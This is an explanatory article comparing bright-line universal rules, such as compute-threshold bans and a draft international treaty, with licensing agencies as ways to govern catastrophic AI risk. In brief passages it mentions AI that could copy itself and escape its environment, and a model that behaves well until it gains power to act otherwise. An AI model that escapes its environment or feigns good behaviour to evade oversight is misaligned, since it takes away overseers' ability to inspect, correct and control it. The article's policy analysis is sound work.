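# Universal rules versus larger government agencies as responses to catastrophic technology risk

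## What the choice is between

Universal rules and regulatory agencies are two ways for a government to control a technology that could cause a catastrophe. A universal rule is a law that applies the same specific requirement to every actor, ideally including governments and militaries. An agency is a government body with its own staff and with delegated powers to make rules, license, inspect or punish. For artificial intelligence (AI), a universal rule might forbid anyone to train a model above a stated size. An agency might examine each large model a company proposes to train and decide whether the company may go ahead. Both could stop the same model, but the legislature would set the size limit in advance, while the agency would decide after reviewing the company's plans.

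Catastrophic risk here means a chance of harm so large or irreversible that society cannot rely on learning from the first disaster. AI is the main current case, but the same choice has arisen over nuclear power, chemicals, air pollution, aviation, banking, biology and arms control.

Laws that regulate AI models by size usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which count the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Principles to Rules*. The Act allows models above that threshold, but their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Laws of this kind apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. The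 threshold is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the danger it targets. Schuett and colleagues note that computation is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk.

### Four questions inside one choice

The choice between universal rules and larger government agencies combines four questions that have to be answered separately: how specific the requirement is, whether it covers everyone, who writes it, and who enforces it.

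Requirements range in specificity from bright-line rules to standards. A bright-line rule is fixed in advance and can be checked without judgement, such as a numerical limit. A standard states an aim, such as "reasonable care", and someone must decide case by case what it requires. Schuett and colleagues, who call a standard a "principle", give the example of a motorway law that either forbids drivers to exceed 70 miles per hour or requires them to drive at a reasonable speed. With the numerical limit, drivers know beforehand exactly what is lawful, but the limit catches a careful driver speeding on an empty road and misses a reckless one doing 65 in fog. The standard suits both cases better. It also moves much of the work of settling details from drafting to enforcement, and gives more discretion to whoever applies it. Discretion is an official's legal freedom to decide what to require,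 of whom and when.

A very specific requirement can still cover very few people. A Canadian directive requires the federal government to follow published criteria and give notice and reasons when it automates decisions about individuals. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* (2026) praises the directive as a model of rule-bound government, but it covers only the government's own use of AI, not private companies. A limit on training could bind every company but exempt the army. Even a law without exemptions normally applies only within the country that passed it.

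Who writes a rule and how specific it is are separate questions, though people tend to picture legislatures writing precise rules and agencies exercising judgement. James Landis, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, gives a counterexample in *Administrative Policies and the Courts* (1938). Congress had outlawed manipulative, deceptive or fraudulent devices in over-the-counter dealing in general terms and left the SEC to define them. The SEC then wrote precise requirements, including one that a broker who controlled the company behind a security, or was controlled by it, disclose this before making any contract with a customer. Private bodies can also supply the detail. Schuett and colleagues point out that in the EU, a company that follows a technical standard from an officially appointed standards body is presumed to have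 complied with the law.

Enforcement can come before or after harm. Licensing forbids an activity until an official approves it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Fines and criminal penalties can punish a violation that has not yet hurt anyone, if someone detects it.

Three familiar arrangements give different sets of answers.

| | Statutory ban on training above a stated size | Licensing commission | Duty of reasonable care |
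|---|---|---|---|
| How specific is it? | A bright line | Often a broad aim in the statute, with detail in regulations and licence conditions | A standard |
| Whom does it cover? | Everyone within the country's jurisdiction, unless the statute makes exceptions | Everyone who wants to do the licensed activity, though conditions may differ between applicants | In principle everyone whose conduct could injure others |
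| Who writes it? | The legislature | The legislature in outline, the commission in substance | Judges, one case at a time |
| Who enforces it? | Prosecutors and courts, with help from whoever inspects | The commission, by refusing or withdrawing licences, usually subject to review in court | Injured people who sue, and the courts that hear them |

The duty of care covers nearly everyone but has almost no fixed content, so it is not a universal rule in the sense used here. Licensing commissions are well established in the United States. After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license AI, Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023) listed federal licences for nuclear reactors, aircraft and broadcasting among the precedents. The ban needs somebody to find out who is training what. This is part of verification, which covers the inspections,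 records and monitoring that show whether people are obeying a rule.

### Why catastrophic risk strains every ordinary method

Lawmakers improve ordinary safety law by learning from its failures. If a speed limit is too high, the casualty figures show it and lawmakers lower it. Agencies learn from accidents in much the same way, and courts learn from the injury cases they hear. With a catastrophic risk, the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. Just Security describes the danger from uncontrollable AI as one that is not confined to any jurisdiction and would arrive "all at once", which would leave no time to correct the law.

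Liability is also limited because nobody can pay more than they have. Suppose a company with assets of $1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million, a thousandth of the expected harm. The threat of damages works well for car accidents, but it gives this company very little reason to spend money on safety. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap, but insurers have finite assets too.

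The lack of past cases makes judgement difficult for everyone involved. Thirty years without a disaster cannot rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a yearly chance of one of about 9 per cent, assuming that chance has stayed constant. A legislature has little evidence for setting a numerical limit, a licensing official has little for assessing an application, and a judge has few precedents for what "reasonable" means.

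Another problem is that a single evader could cause a catastrophe. If 95 of every 100 drivers keep to a speed limit, the road is much safer than it would be without one. But suppose that 20 organisations could each build something capable of causing a catastrophe, and that each has an independent 95 per cent chance of obeying the law. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. One violation would not necessarily cause a disaster, but a level of compliance that would count as a success in most fields may be too low in this one. The problem is the same whether the evader breaks a statute or operates without a licence, and it is worse if the evader is in another country.

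These features are stronger in some hazards than in others. Nuclear power has a record of accidents to study, and banks fail often enough for regulators to gain experience. The case for treating a hazard differently from ordinary risks therefore depends on how many of these features it has, and how strongly.

### Hayek and Landis

The two positions go back to an argument in the 1930s and 1940s about government's role in the economy. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, held that a free state limits itself to rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan around it. Hayek wanted officials to have as little discretion as possible. He worried that words such as "fair" and "reasonable" in a statute leave the real decision to a judge or an authority. He also considered it a privilege when only people designated by an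 authority may make or sell something, which describes many licences. Hayek did accept safety laws, such as factory laws and building regulations, so long as they were general, permanent and not a means of favouring or harming particular people.

Landis had made the opposite case in 1938, in lectures at Yale that became the book *The Administrative Process*. One of his examples was railway rates, which had passed through versions of all three arrangements in the table. As Landis tells it, courts at first judged whether an individual charge was reasonable, but a lawsuit over one charge did not show them the railway's finances as a whole. Several Midwestern legislatures then set maximum rates by statute, and the Supreme Court upheld the method in 1877. The work proved too technical for legislatures, so they created commissions to do it. Landis concluded that policy in such fields should come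 from "men bred to the facts". But according to Fuchs's (1939) review of the book, he left to the legislature the choices on which whole classes of people had fixed loyalties, because only a political decision would carry enough authority to be enforceable.

Both arguments are somewhat weaker when applied to catastrophic risk. Hayek thought that a rule's content often matters less than its universal enforcement, as with the rule for which side of the road to drive on. Either side works, but a safety limit set at the wrong level may protect nobody. Landis attributed the SEC's expertise to broad experience with actual market practices, but regulators have much less experience to draw on when a hazard has few past cases.

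### State capacity and accountability

Much of the dispute depends on the limits of state capacity and accountability. State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out what its laws require, including staff, skill, information and money. Accountability is the obligation of those who hold power to answer to somebody who can correct them. People who doubt that the state can recruit and keep good experts have a reason to prefer rules that need little judgement, while those who doubt that a legislature can understand the technology, or amend a bad law in time, have a reason to prefer an agency.

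In *Report on Regulatory Agencies to the President-Elect*, written for John F. Kennedy, Landis (1960) still held that Congress had delegated these problems because it had "neither the time nor the capacity" to handle them, but he showed that the agencies were short of both too. In 1950 the SEC had 1,060 authorised employees and received 496 registration statements, which companies file before selling new securities. In 1960 it had 954 employees and received 1,628 statements, so staff per filing had dropped from about 2.1 to 0.6. A statutory waiting period of 20 days had stretched to between 40 and 60. The Federal Power Commission, which set natural gas rates, announced that its existing staff would need 13 years to clear 2,313 pending cases. With the new cases it expected in the meantime, it could not catch up until 2043 even if its staff tripled. Landis blamed this partly on tight budgets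 and partly on commissions that put off hard decisions in the hope that Congress would relieve them of the problem.

Accountability is harder to quantify. The law tries to protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the head of government. This keeps politicians from overruling experts for bad reasons, but it also gives voters less influence over decisions. A presidential committee complained in 1937 that such agencies had become a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government. *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* (Cuéllar, 2015) finds that Landis never fully faced the tension between decisions by experts and the political pressures that make democracy both messy and legitimate. Agencies also don't always need an established rule before they act. In a 1947 case that the Heritage Foundation's *The Birth of the Administrative State* recounts critically, the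 Supreme Court declined to limit the SEC to acting on rules it had already established, saying this would make administration "inflexible".

Companies may steer the agency that regulates them, just as elected officials may. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a rule comes to favour the interests of those it regulates, and it can affect a statute as well as a commission. Brookings observes that licensing, for example, tends to entrench the companies that already hold licences, since a newcomer must win over the licensing authority before it can compete.

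A government that adopts neither a universal rule nor a new agency may still exercise considerable power. Just Security compares the EU, Canada, Japan and the United States by whether law constrains each government's power over AI. It places the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI statute, at the discretionary end. When the AI company Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. It separately used an export-control directive to make Anthropic block foreign users from one of its models.

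## The case for specific rules that bind everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, makes the most uncompromising case for a universal rule. He expects that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every kind of thinking, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky 2026) argues that only the force of law could prevent this, and that the law must apply everywhere and use force in ways people can predict and avoid.

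Yudkowsky accepts the libertarian point that every law rests on violence. Someone who refuses to pay taxes and fines, and then tries to escape from jail, may end up facing a gun. But he thinks most people rightly see a difference between law and banditry. Lawful force comes from a short list of sources, such as a country, a state and a city, and an ordinary person can learn what each of them forbids. He concedes that such laws may still be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two-thirds of the harvest but knows exactly how to avoid punishment. Hayek also wanted laws to be predictable in this way, though he was not thinking of anything like a worldwide ban on a technology.

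Yudkowsky decides how widely a law should apply by asking who could be harmed. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally let them decide. Cigarette smoke also harms bystanders, so laws are justified, but they can differ between cities and countries. A superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so it calls for a treaty.

Yudkowsky argues that narrower measures fail because everyone in the AI industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. If a researcher died, somebody else would make a different discovery a few months later. A country that banned data centres would be no safer from a superintelligence built in Iceland. Yudkowsky made this last point to the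 backers of a proposed national ban on new data centres, who later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

Yudkowsky contrasts AI with coal. Blocking one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, so partial success is worth having. He argues that stopping 5 per cent of AI research would save nobody, because everyone would still die slightly later. To prevent this, force has to be "uniform and universal". He uses the same reasoning against political violence. Writing after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, he argues that such attacks frighten the public while the industry carries on.

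Yudkowsky had described the prohibition in *TIME* in 2023, calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He also wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, to be lowered as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wanted member countries to be willing to destroy the cluster in an airstrike.

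The claim that partial measures achieve nothing is too strong, even on estimates from Yudkowsky's own institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. They think a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if nobody could use that time to make AI safer or to negotiate a wider ban. His argument also applies only to hazards where a single violation could kill everyone, which by his own account excludes coal.

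### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted the kind of agreement Yudkowsky wants. A coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers knew how to do so safely, which might take decades. Each government would have to obey the limits itself and impose them on everyone in its jurisdiction.

| Activity | What the draft requires |
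|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | A ban |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | A ban |
| Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance approval, then monitoring |
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Holding a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Placement at a declared and monitored site |

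The limit on chips supports the limits on training. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's calculation, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations but two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with the largest legal undeclared cluster could therefore reach the lower training threshold easily, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

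These limits are strict. The upper threshold is a tenth of the EU's, and crossing the EU's only triggers extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that limit by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore use computation as a proxy and set the limit low to leave a margin for error.

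Better training methods would reduce that margin. The draft relies on a trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for four years, the requirement would shrink 81-fold, and a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. A single invention can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish any research that the coalition's officials classed as prohibited.

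Although this scheme includes a ban, it also licenses runs between its two main thresholds, which requires official judgement at several points. The developer would have to disclose its code and data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The inspectors would also check that the developer used only techniques on an official list.

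The ban is flexible too. The coalition's technical body could authorise runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and anything else its director-general considered safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the exception. In an emergency, the director-general could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, and the change would last longer only if both countries agreed. The research restrictions apply to work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, which is a standard that requires judgement rather than a precise rule.

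One clause of the agreement would presume that a developer who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build a superintelligence. Enforcers would only need to show that the training run was too large, without having to prove what the developer intended or that the model was dangerous.

### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants controls that bind everyone because he fears the people who would operate them. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 per cent. But he was also deeply afraid of the obvious remedy, "let's put all the power into the org", because such an organisation could become a surveillance state that nobody could escape. He gave the example of Russia, where the authorities sometimes let a protest go ahead, use cameras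 and facial recognition to identify the participants, and visit them at night days or weeks later.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this fear extends beyond libertarians. He said many people might accept a world authority run by their own government but would be less keen on one run by a major power chosen at random. He saw the same distrust in many countries' bans on American technology, imposed partly for fear of American spying.

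In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes a way to slow AI down without giving anyone the power to choose who may continue. He would prefer to rely on liability and turn to this "soft pause" only if convinced that liability was too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if AI shows signs of becoming catastrophically dangerous. Manufacturers would put a secure control chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

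Each week's signatures would work on every machine, because they would not identify any particular one. The three bodies could still secretly send the signatures only to a favoured army. To prevent this, Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that every operator could read. The army could then keep its machines running only if everyone else could too.

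A legal order to shut down lacks this property, because officials can always write an exemption into it. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any ordinary safety law to exempt them and the companies that work closely with them. Building the restriction into the hardware makes exemptions harder but not impossible. A government that manufactures its own chips could leave out the control, and Buterin relies on random inspections to catch this. The design also does not restrict machines already in use without the control chip.

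The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues fixes the limits in advance and lets officials make exceptions, whereas Buterin's soft pause rules out exceptions but lets officials decide when to pause. Because the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. This gives each body a great deal of discretion, but no way to favour anyone. Buterin regards the scheme as a stopgap because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier.

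### Four separate arguments

These proposals rest on the arguments that universal rules need less competence from officials, leave less room for favouritism, let rivals trust one another, and are easier to understand for the people they bind. A proposal can have only some of these advantages.

The economist John Cochrane argues in an essay that regulators lack the foresight to manage a new technology and that industry tends to capture them. A reader of the essay, writing in an online forum, agreed that regulation of AI would probably go badly and for that reason preferred an international pause, which would involve "less need for government competence on detailed technical matters".

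For the largest AI training runs, a specific rule works better than an agency's judgment about safety. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody, including regulators and standards bodies, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. An agency that had to certify a superintelligence as safe would therefore have to answer a question that the best researchers cannot. Under a rule that limits the size of training runs, inspectors would only have to count the operations in a run, which is much easier.

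The claim holds up less well elsewhere in the draft. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors would have to read training code, recognise unfamiliar techniques and notice worrying abilities as they emerged. Other officials would have to judge which lines of research lead towards superintelligence, find hidden chips and work out what declared chips were doing. The coalition would need less of this expertise if it banned every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but that would also stop a lot of harmless work. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes an earlier debate about pausing AI, in which there was some agreement that governments would ban models above a certain size, perhaps that of OpenAI's GPT-4, while smaller models might be left alone or might face a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. A ban spares officials the hardest judgement about safety, but they still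 need considerable technical skill.

Favouritism is easier to spot under a numerical limit than under a licensing commission, which can approve one company and refuse another for reasons that outsiders struggle to assess. If the law forbids all training runs above a certain size, anyone who knows the sizes of two runs can see whether the government has treated them alike. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face the same prohibition as everybody else on Earth. A legislature can still write an exemption for a favoured company into the law, but opponents can see it because the law is published.

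The MIRI draft only partly meets this ideal. Its limits apply to armies and intelligence services, but inspections of their sensitive sites could be less intrusive. Scher and colleagues included this provision to make the agreement acceptable to governments, and they admit that it could damage the agreement if other countries thought it unfair. The director-general could also use the power to make exceptions to grant favours. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that controls the agreement, each with a veto. Other countries would have to obey the same limits without a vote on changing them.

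Equal treatment matters most between rival states. In his 2023 article, Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States moved first, China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Buterin objects that export controls on AI chips rest on the assumption that "our side" is trustworthy and the other is not. He also rejects a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI and then press China into accepting limits. Buterin would rather do the hard work of negotiating limits that apply equally to everyone.

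A precise limit helps because a rival can check it. If a treaty required only "reasonable care", each government would judge its own laboratories, and the other would have little basis to object. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which left less room for dispute by capping American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But a numerical limit is of little use if nobody outside can measure compliance. A 1963 treaty had banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were difficult to detect. Scher and colleagues do not expect promises alone to create trust over AI. They assume that each side would suspect the other of hiding chips, so inspectors would have to visit the sites.

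This argument supports the draft's limits on chips and training much better than its limits on research. An inspector can count chips, but the coalition would have to rely on interviews, informants and auditors placed inside organisations to find out whether a laboratory is developing a forbidden training method. Governments could easily disagree about the findings.

The last argument is that people can understand a simple prohibition and stay clear of it. Yudkowsky says that, for most of the world, the new law would add only one small item to the list of forbidden things: spending billions of dollars on smuggled chips and an illegal data centre to build a superintelligence. The draft's limit on chips is high enough that a hobbyist would not cross it by accident with a few old gaming consoles. Researchers would find the law harder to follow, because a mathematician or programmer might not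 know whether an idea would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence until after having it. The draft would let researchers ask officials where the boundary lay, and it provides a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident. Those measures would help, but researchers who must ask an official what is legal do not have the simple rule that Yudkowsky describes.

Yudkowsky wants states to understand the rule as well, because wars can begin when one government misreads another's threats. He mentions one historical view that Hitler thought Britain's warnings over Poland were conciliatory because they were written in polite diplomatic language. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, Yudkowsky would have diplomats tell it plainly that the data centre would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. This would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding,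 but a government with about 50 nuclear weapons might understand the threat and defy it anyway. Yudkowsky thinks North Korea would not retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he would accept the risk that it might.

He also denies that a worldwide ban requires a worldwide tyranny. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could keep nuclear weapons from spreading to every country. Governments slowed the spread without one, and ordinary people did not have to take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But this precedent falls short of the standard Yudkowsky sets for AI. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty, and they regard even one such failure with superintelligence as intolerable.

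### Safe work that a ban would stop

A limit on computation would stop a harmless model along with a dangerous one of the same size. Supporters of a ban acknowledge this drawback. Scher and colleagues say that their proposed agreement would sacrifice beneficial uses of AI, that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

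Supporters of universal rules think the burden is justified because no one knows how much training would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and a mistake might be impossible to reverse. They would therefore stop training well short of any plausible danger point, and they think a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be reason enough to do so. Waiting for clearer evidence could also lead to harsher laws. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how companies train new ones, and that requires more intrusive monitoring.

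Their other defence is that much useful AI would survive. People could keep using existing models and train small ones without permission, and research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, could continue. The assurance about existing models made more sense in 2025 than it does now, because a ban on new training achieves less as the models it leaves in use become more capable. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky, writing in 2026, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found critical security flaws in every operating system and browser, and that someone misusing it could have brought down the US power grid.

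Yudkowsky was less willing to make exceptions. In 2023 he said he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, if it learned nothing from internet text and never began to talk or plan. He would have dropped even that exemption if it complicated the ban. His reluctance makes sense, because each exception allows some useful work but requires an official to decide who qualifies, which weakens the arguments about competence and favouritism. Buterin avoids much of the problem by restricting only industrial hardware, and only during an emergency. Until then, he argues, the ability to pause would do developers little harm. Once a pause began, however, it would stop AI research at hospitals as well as at arms manufacturers.

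These replies work less well for research on AI safety itself. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that work on making AI safe is almost inseparable from work on making it more capable, so halting one might stall the other. According to the essay, safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. They mostly worked on theory and philosophical arguments, with an occasional toy experiment, and the essay considers the results poor.

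Researchers would be better placed under the MIRI draft. They could study dozens of large models that already exist, and the coalition could authorise bigger training runs for safety tests. But further training of the existing models could not exceed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP without an exception, and some new safety methods might also make an AI more capable. Under the draft, the coalition's research officials would decide whether to allow such a method, a question that a limit on computation could not settle.

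## The case for larger agencies

Supporters of a larger agency think that most of the important decisions about a dangerous technology require somebody to examine the new training method, reactor or drug and decide whether it is safe enough to go ahead. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023) describes three features of advanced AI that make it hard to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software. Developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is released. A dangerous ability can also spread quickly through theft, copying or open publication. The paper recommends that experts set safety standards and keep them up to date, that governments be able to see what companies are building, and that officials have the power to enforce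 the standards, possibly through licences.

Much of the evidence that officials would need is inside the companies. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders can measure an improvement by testing released models, but they would struggle to work out its cause. An agency that could demand records and send inspectors would not have to depend on the company's cooperation, as an evaluator without legal powers does.

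The agency would also need to be able to stop an activity before anyone was hurt, since fines and damages come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objects to letting AI companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

Some supporters would build the expertise first and design the permanent system later. S. 2938, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI and recommend a system of federal oversight within 360 days. The department would also develop options, including nationalisation, for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise.

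Yudkowsky and MIRI doubt that any official could tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, while supporters of agencies doubt that any legislator could choose the right limit years ahead. An agency has the advantage over a fixed rule only if its inspections reveal something useful. This is plausible for a model that helps people make weapons, because experts can test for that ability, but much less plausible for a model that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise.

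### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom (2019), a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, made the most far-reaching case for stronger government in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than wisdom.

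His main example changes one fact of physics. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Cities could not survive long if even a few people wanted to destroy them.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. The default condition has three parts: states have limited ability to stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve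 global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

Ordinary policing would fail against such a technology. If one person in a million wanted to use it, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide, and a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" to show how far prevention might have to go. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would search the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers would respond to the alerts.

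Other black balls would require global governance more than policing. Two rival states might each be able to destroy the other by striking first, or billions of people might each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, with disastrous combined effects. Scientists might also cause a disaster by accident. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American physicists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react.

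Bostrom thought the vulnerable world hypothesis gave a reason for stronger policing and global governance, though other considerations might outweigh that reason. He warned that the tools of the panopticon could also entrench a tyranny, and he did not recommend building it. But he thought governments should consider developing the capacity for it early, because they might not have time to do so after someone invented a technology that could destroy civilization.

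Bostrom's argument supports enforcement more strongly than it supports official discretion. A worldwide ban on the glass-and-metal bomb would be a universal rule, and the police would merely enforce it. Officials need discretion because nobody knows which technology will be the black ball, so somebody has to recognise it and respond. The argument applies only partly to AI. As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch data centres and leave everyone else alone. If better methods made it possible to train one on a few home computers, AI would become much more like the glass-and-metal bomb.

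### Proposals to license AI

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman made a much more modest request for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. By May 2025 he had turned against requiring approval before release, telling another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous". In September 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) counted Altman among the industry leaders who disagreed with President Donald Trump about the need for more oversight.

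The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large AI companies, studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a possible model in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute traced much of the FDA's power to its control over entry to the market. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe and works, and much of that evidence would not exist if the FDA did not demand it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the FDA weighs a drug's benefits and harms for a stated use, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

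ControlAI, a London nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed a national regulator with broader powers in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The regulator would require separate licences to train a powerful model, operate a large data centre, and put an approved model to a major new use. ControlAI would also prohibit outright superintelligence, AI that improves other AI, and AI that can break out of the environment it runs in.

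### How a licence would work

A drug company applies to the FDA twice. After laboratory and animal studies, it asks to test the drug on people, and it can begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. When the trials are over, it applies to sell the drug.

An AI licence would likewise need two stages, because a model could cause harm before its release. The company might use it internally, or thieves might steal it, while officials were still reviewing the application to release it. The developer would first apply before training, describing the computation, data and methods it planned to use, the abilities it expected the model to have, and its defences against theft. It would apply again before releasing the model.

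The applicant has to supply the evidence. For an AI model, this would include tests of whether the model can help people build weapons or break into computers, reports from outsiders who tried to defeat its safeguards, and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A bill in the Hawaii State Legislature would apply this principle to anyone deploying an AI product in the state, requiring "affirmative proof" of safety. It would also justify regulation even where the evidence of danger was speculative.

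Officials then check the evidence. FDA reviewers can reanalyse a company's trial data, and for most new drugs they aim to decide within ten months of accepting the application. AI reviewers would have to run their own tests, since a developer that tested half-heartedly could miss an ability that users would discover in a week. If the reviewers were still unsure whether a system was safe, a strict law would require them to refuse it. If nobody can prove that a superintelligence is safe, such a law would in effect ban it, but officials could lift the ban, or abandon it under pressure, without going back to the legislature.

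As conditions of approval, the agency might require the developer to pause at set points during training for further tests, offer some abilities only to vetted customers, and report serious incidents within a few days. Monitoring would be harder than it is for drugs, whose formulas stay the same after approval. Developers revise their models and customers connect them to new tools, so the licence would have to specify which changes needed a fresh review.

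The agency's last power is to withdraw the licence. US law normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply first, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires otherwise. The health secretary has a similar emergency power over drugs and used it in 1977 to suspend phenformin, a diabetes treatment. An AI company could switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but it could not recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Reviewers would therefore have to treat permission to publish weights as effectively permanent when deciding whether to grant it.

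### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, have proposed a bill that combines a universal ban with a large new agency. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It has not become law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

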